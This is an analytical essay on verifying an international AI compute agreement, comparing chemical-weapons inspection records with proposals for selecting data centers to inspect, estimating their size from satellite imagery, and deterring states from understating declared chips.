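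Many chemical declarations contain errors. In 108 of the 200 industrial inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Because of declaration errors, three teams went to OCPFs that were not open to inspection. Of the 807 international shipments of scheduled chemicals that were large enough to require declaration, 567 showed discrepancies, for example between the exporter's and importer's figures.

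None of this shows that a state understated a site to avoid a visit. The three wasted trips came from errors that made inspection more likely, and the OPCW report does not say whether the missing information in the other cases would have raised or lowered a site's score. The yearly notes on site selection cannot show whether any state understated a site either. They compare the scores of the sites drawn with the scores of all the sites, and both come from the declarations, so an understated site would look like any other low-scoring site.

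Syria is the clearest case of a state hiding chemical facilities from the OPCW. It amended its first declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about the declaration remained unresolved. But Syria was hiding a weapons program, and it omitted facilities rather than understating their size. A special team investigated the gaps in the declaration, separately from the random selection of chemical plants for inspection.

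In the nuclear case, understatement is hard to separate from the violation itself. A state that declared 400 kilograms of plutonium at a plant with 900 would lower the inspection limit from 900 to 600 person-days, but it would also be hiding 500 kilograms of plutonium, which inspectors are there to find. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's sample analysis indicated several. North Korea was probably trying mainly to hide the plutonium, not to reduce inspection.

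The method that revealed understatement by Spanish firms would be difficult to use here because it relied on exact reported revenues, while the OPCW's score uses production ranges. A plant just under 1,000 tonnes would look like any other in its range. In 2024, 176 of the 4,617 declared OCPFs were below the threshold for inspection. Even if all 176 were understated, they would make up only 4 percent of the list, but that figure leaves out any plants a state had understated so far that it no longer had to declare them.

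The OPCW has also found very few violations of any kind at these sites. It carried out 521 OCPF inspections between April 2000 and December 2007 and detected no violations. It recorded no "uncertainties" in its 2024 industrial inspections, although 11 of them raised issues that needed further attention.

A run of clean inspections limits how common violations can be, if inspectors would recognize them. If more than 0.57 percent of visits would have found a violation, the chance of 521 clean visits in a row would have been less than 5 percent. If the visited sites had been a fair sample, there could have been up to about 26 violations among the roughly 4,560 sites open to inspection. If inspectors would have noticed only one violation in ten, the limit rises to about 260. But the visited sites were not a fair sample, because the equal-country draw was unlikely to pick any given site in a country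 with a large chemical industry.

The same record makes the 1 percent chance in the table of country weights look too high. If each visit had a 1 percent chance of finding a violation, 521 visits would all find no violations only about once in 190 times. With a 0.1 percent chance, this would happen 59 percent of the time. Sengupta and Hassan also ran their model with lower chances, and the best weights hardly changed.

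Clean inspections provide even less evidence about understated sites, because understating a site reduces its chance of a visit. If a state understated a site enough to move it from pool A to pool C, inspectors would be about 17 times less likely to go there.

Several explanations fit the record equally well. Perhaps hardly any chemical plants are used for weapons, or the threat of inspection deters governments from using them that way. Inspectors may also be unable to recognize a violation in a few days, since an average OCPF inspection takes about eight inspector-days. Or violators may keep their work off the list, as Syria did.

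Plant managers also have less reason to understate under the chemical treaty than data center operators probably would under an AI agreement. An OCPF has about a 3 percent chance of a visit each year, and the visit is short. Half of the weight in the formula doesn't depend on the site's score, so a plant manager would gain very little by understating. In the ten-site example, the largest site has a 0.8 chance of a visit every round, and the inspectors might find a banned training run. The lack of known cases of understatement among chemical plants is therefore weak evidence that AI data centers would be declared honestly.

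## Ways to reduce the gain from understatement

An inspectorate cannot count on honest declarations, but it can make understatement less rewarding by limiting how far it lowers a site's chance of a visit, raising the chance of catching the state, or raising the penalty. In the ten-site example, the hardest understatement to deter is declaring site A at 25,000 chips instead of 400,000, which would take a penalty worth nine visits.

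### Outside estimates as a minimum size

People outside a country can estimate the size of its large data centers. For each site, the inspectorate could use the declared size or the low end of an outside estimate, whichever is larger. Suppose satellite images suggest that A holds 400,000 chips, give or take 25 percent. The low end is 300,000, so A's selection probability is at least 2 × 300/900, or 0.67, whatever the state declares. A penalty worth a fifth of a visit would then deter any understatement. If the estimate were 25 percent too low, the low end would be 225,000 and the minimum probability would be 0.55.

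Using the low end of the estimate protects honest states from bad estimates. If analysts thought site C had 150,000 chips when it had 100,000, the rule would treat it as having 112,500, and its probability of selection would rise only from 0.20 to 0.22.

Epoch AI starts its estimates with the cooling equipment. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, counts the units and measures their fans. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products that predicts a unit's capacity from its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst multiplies that capacity by the number of units and adjusts for heat that does not come from the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each gave an estimate of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit document corresponds to about 212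 MW.

Epoch has learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with figures such as power estimates based on the number of chips, and the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. An allowance of 25 percent would have covered the worst shortfall. But Epoch tuned the model on the same cases, and product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. With Epoch's broader margin, a factor of 1.4, A's minimum probability would be 0.65.

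These are Epoch's own checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with company announcements for two sites, Khazna's in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus in Memphis. It finds inconsistencies and concludes that nobody should rely only on official timelines, permits and company publications. It draws on Epoch's project, to which its author had contributed, so it is not an independent check on Epoch's numbers. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all hard to determine from images.

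Estimates of a site's power are better when they draw on several kinds of evidence. Epoch has six sources for the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, including the substations, the cooling equipment and the gas turbines. The resulting estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Air-quality permits list backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches a site's peak demand, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites.

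The images are cheap. Commercial providers charge between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts' time would probably cost more.

The method works best for large sites, and Epoch's list mainly covers sites of about 100 MW or more. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, A, B, C and D would need at least 145 MW each and the other six at most 73 MW. The rule would therefore cover the four sites that hold 80 percent of the chips. Smaller sites also gain less from understatement. Declaring G at 5,000 chips instead of 25,000 would lower its selection probability from 0.05 to 0.01.

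A more serious problem is that Epoch's error figures come from companies that had little reason to hide their cooling equipment, while a state that knew the rule would have a reason to. Amazon's standard data center already has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch says it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. An agreement could forbid states to conceal cooling equipment, but it would be hard to prove that a state had put a roof over its chillers to deceive anyone. However, Epoch expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as chips draw more power.

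A state could also lie about the type of chip, since images show a site's power but not which processors it uses. If it claimed that A held B300s, which need about 2.2 kilowatts each, A's 580 MW would correspond to only 264,000 chips. The low end would then be 198,000 and the probability 0.50. The inspectorate can avoid this by using IT power as the measure of size, so that it never has to convert the estimate into chips.

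Governments would also argue about whose estimates to use. Epoch's database consists mostly of American sites, and public permit records vary a lot between countries, so estimates for the United States would probably have narrower margins. The rule would then hold American declarations to a tighter limit than Chinese ones. China might object to foreign analysts deciding how often inspectors come. The inspectorate could make its own estimates by a published method and let a state challenge them with electricity-meter readings or by inviting inspectors to the site, which a state trying to avoid inspection would be reluctant to do.

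### Chips delivered and chips declared

Second, the inspectorate can compare the chips a state has received with the chips it declares. If makers' delivery records show a million chips and the state declares A at 50,000, its register adds up to 650,000. The inspectorate then knows before any inspection that 350,000 chips are unaccounted for.

To make the totals match, the state would have to declare those 350,000 chips somewhere they are not. The simplest way would be to declare all of them at one empty site, which two proportional visits would find with probability 0.70. Spreading them over many small empty sites would lower this to about 0.58, still far above the 0.15 probability of a visit to A.

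Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, is an example of comparing chip imports with the equipment cataloged at a company's sites. Thairath, citing Bloomberg, reports that customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show Megaspeed imported around 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports.

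A gap like this does not prove that chips went to China, because some could have been in storage or in transit. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office relays a report that U.S. officials found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. Satellite estimates would miss boxed chips too, because they use no power or cooling. In its model of smuggling, Epoch allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted no chips.

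Governments have not settled the question. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check in June 2025. In November 2026, the investigation was still open and the U.S. had disclosed no charges. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred the company from buying American chips later that month. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company has hired a law firm to count its GPUs and that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence of its hardware leaving the country. An inspectorate that found a similar gap would still have to count the chips on site.

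Serial numbers can sometimes help locate chips. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial numbers of a server system with 72 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese documents that placed it in a Shanghai data center. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte, which assembled the system, traced the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. With a register of serial numbers like the one MIRI proposes, an inspectorate could similarly trace any chip that turned up in a photograph, a loan document or a repair shop.

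But the records have large gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors, server builders and cloud companies, so it often does not deal with the final user. After the Shanghai discovery, Malaysia's trade minister had to urge Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). An agreement would need to require chip makers and server builders to hand over such records routinely.

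Trade data alone miss most smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research organization that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power, and a comparison based on legal imports and domestic production would miss all of it. Epoch's range is wide partly because nobody knows what share of diversion is detected. Epoch assumes about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

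The check is also weaker for countries that make their own chips. China could falsify the delivery records for Huawei's chips as easily as its declarations, unless foreign inspectors were stationed at the factories. That would be expensive, although there are few such factories.

### Inspections that fake servers could pass

A state that declares chips where there are none has to put something else in the building. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 Department of Justice press release, describes how three men allegedly did this. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

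When the manufacturer came to audit the company's stock, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work. They later staged some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers to the dummies. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. The press release does not name the manufacturer, which Epoch identifies as Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reports that the indictment does not name Supermicro either, and that Supermicro says it is cooperating with law enforcement.

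Inspectors who only compare stickers with a register could be fooled in the same way. They would have to switch on the sampled servers and run a short test, which a dummy would fail. Shavit's scheme includes a stronger version of this check, in which inspectors read an activity log stored on each chip.

Operators can also remove real chips after an inspection. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers installed chips in data centers abroad, waited until they had cleared inspection, and then dismantled them and shipped them to China. According to The Decoder, the smugglers allegedly preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport, and Nvidia said it had no evidence of such phantom data centers. If this happened, the inspection took place at a predictable time. Under a random draw,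 a site inspected in one round can be drawn again in the next, provided the inspectorate resists complaints about repeat visits.

### A minimum chance for every site

The inspectorate can set a selection floor without outside information by averaging each site's probability under an equal-chance draw with its probability under proportional selection. In the ten-site example, this gives every site a probability of at least 0.10, however few chips the state declares there. The chemical lottery already mixes the two methods this way within each country.

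With the floor, A's probability of inspection would rise from 0.15 to 0.18 if the state declared 50,000 chips there, and from 0.08 to 0.14 if it declared 25,000. If the state declared A honestly, the probability would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The floor lowers the probability for an honest declaration more than it raises the probability for an understated one, but both changes reduce the gain from lying.

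| Weight on the equal-chance draw | A declared honestly | A declared at 25,000 | Penalty that deters any understatement of A, in visits | Chance of finding a violation on a random chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.08 | no fixed penalty does | 0.46 |
| A quarter | 0.65 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.39 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Three quarters | 0.35 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

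The penalty column assumes that a visit always exposes an understatement. With the half-and-half mix, a penalty equal to four visits is always enough, but detection when everyone is honest drops from 0.46 to 0.33 because more of the visits go to small sites.

A floor is much weaker on a long register. With 999 sites and ten visits, giving half the weight to equal-chance selection sets a minimum probability of only 0.005 per site, and more than half of the equal-chance visits would go to sites that hardly matter. A state could deliberately cut the minimum from 0.10 to 0.01 by adding 90 tiny sites of 24 chips each to the ten in the example, which would take only 2,160 chips. The inspectorate could limit equal-chance selection to sites with, say, a grid connection or cooling plant above a certain size, but it would then depend on outside evidence again.

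### Extra visits where the evidence disagrees

The inspectorate could also keep a visit in reserve for any site that looks much larger from outside than its declared size, for example when an estimate is more than twice that size. If analysts estimate A's size correctly, declaring fewer than 200,000 chips there would then guarantee a visit.

The threshold has to be high because some honest sites will look larger than they are. About one in five of Epoch's estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. If half of those are too high, a threshold of 1.4 would flag about ten honest sites on a list of 99, enough to use up a round of ten visits. A threshold of two would flag fewer than one on average, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Some errors will not follow that curve. For example, Epoch once used the model for the wrong kind of cooling unit at Microsoft's Fairwater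 site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which it recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

A mistaken flag leads to one extra visit for an honest state, provided nobody treats the flag as an accusation. That condition matters because, as Lippitz and Strait point out about arms control, false accusations make compliance less worthwhile. The inspectorate could keep its flags confidential. After a clean visit, it could drop the flag until new construction appears and use the inspectors' counts to correct the cooling model.

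Governments may have better information than any satellite company, for example from an informant or an intercepted message, and may not want to reveal the source. A random draw offers some cover, because if a secret tip raises a site's probability from 0.15 to 0.67, a visit there still looks like an ordinary result of the draw. But this conflicts with letting states check the arithmetic afterwards, because the published list would show the site at more than its declared size. It might be simpler to set aside a few visits a year that the inspectorate can assign without giving reasons.

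Secret tips are also easy to abuse. A government could report a rival's most sensitive site just to get inspectors inside. Capping the number of visits that tips can trigger in each country would limit this abuse, but inspectors would sometimes have to ignore a good tip. The inspectorate could also ask for a second, non-government source, such as the serial numbers in the Shanghai case.

### Full counts and graduated penalties

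These extra visits won't deter understatement if inspectors can miss the hidden chips. Counting all the equipment at each visited site would make the chips much harder to miss, and inspectors would not need to read every serial number. If A's chips were in racks of 72, like the system in Shanghai, there would be about 5,600 racks. At a minute per rack, counting them would take about 93 person-hours, or two to three days for a team of five. Inspectors could then open a random sample of racks to check whether they were full. Later draws would use the counted size instead of the declared size.

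The main objection to full counts is that inspectors would have to enter every room, including those used by military customers or competing companies. Operators might let inspectors count racks from the aisles but refuse to let them open the racks. Full counts also make visits to large sites more expensive, which removes part of the advantage of proportional selection.

Penalties can also grow with the amount hidden. A flat penalty gives a state that has decided to lie no reason to keep the lie small. But a fixed fine per hidden chip is not enough. If the rate were just high enough to deter declaring A at 25,000 chips, the penalty for declaring it at 10,000 would be worth about nine visits, although deterring that would take a penalty worth 23.

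Putting the selection rule into the deterrence condition shows what would work. If the state declares z chips at a site and hides h, the penalty has to exceed:

(c / d) × (share of the state's chips at its other sites) × h / z

Here c is the cost to the state of a visit and d is the chance that a visit exposes the hidden chips. For A declared at 50,000, the share is 0.6 and h/z is 7, which gives 4.2 visits if d is one. Since the share is always below one, a penalty of (c/d) × h/z would deter any understatement at any single site. Because this penalty depends on the ratio of hidden to declared chips, it would be very small for honest mistakes. A site that declared 380,000 chips and had 400,000 would face a penalty worth about a twentieth of a visit. The agreement would therefore not need a tolerance that states could exploit.

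Because these penalties are measured in visits, the inspectorate could impose them as visits. A state that declared 50,000 chips at a site and hid another 350,000 would get seven extra visits there if caught. This would be easier to agree on than sanctions, which governments may hesitate to use against a powerful state. But in the example, seven visits would use up three and a half rounds of the inspectorate's budget unless the state pays for them. The threat would also matter little to a state that hid the chips for a banned training run and has already finished it, so the agreement would still need the heavier punishment it sets for the run itself.

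### Sites the state never declared

Only some of these remedies help against undeclared sites. A selection floor does not help, and a full count at a declared site can at most show that chips have left it.

Satellite images help the most. Epoch distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. While studying Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, it found Amazon and Microsoft data centers it had not known about. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the area and confirmed the site by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. Small sites in ordinary buildings would be much harder to find this way.

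Once analysts find an undeclared site, the inspectorate could add it to the list at the low end of its estimated size. An eleventh site with 100,000 chips would enter the draw at 75,000 and have a 0.14 probability of selection. The state might deny that the building is a data center and refuse to let inspectors in, so the agreement would also need challenge inspections.

Delivery records can show that chips are unaccounted for even when nobody knows where to look, and a stray serial number can sometimes show where they are.

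Penalties need a separate rule for undeclared sites, because the ratio of hidden to declared chips is undefined when nothing is declared. The penalty for not declaring a site would have to be much heavier than the one for understating it, since inspectors are less likely to find an undeclared site. Otherwise, a state that expected a heavy penalty for declaring only 25,000 chips at A would do better not to declare A.
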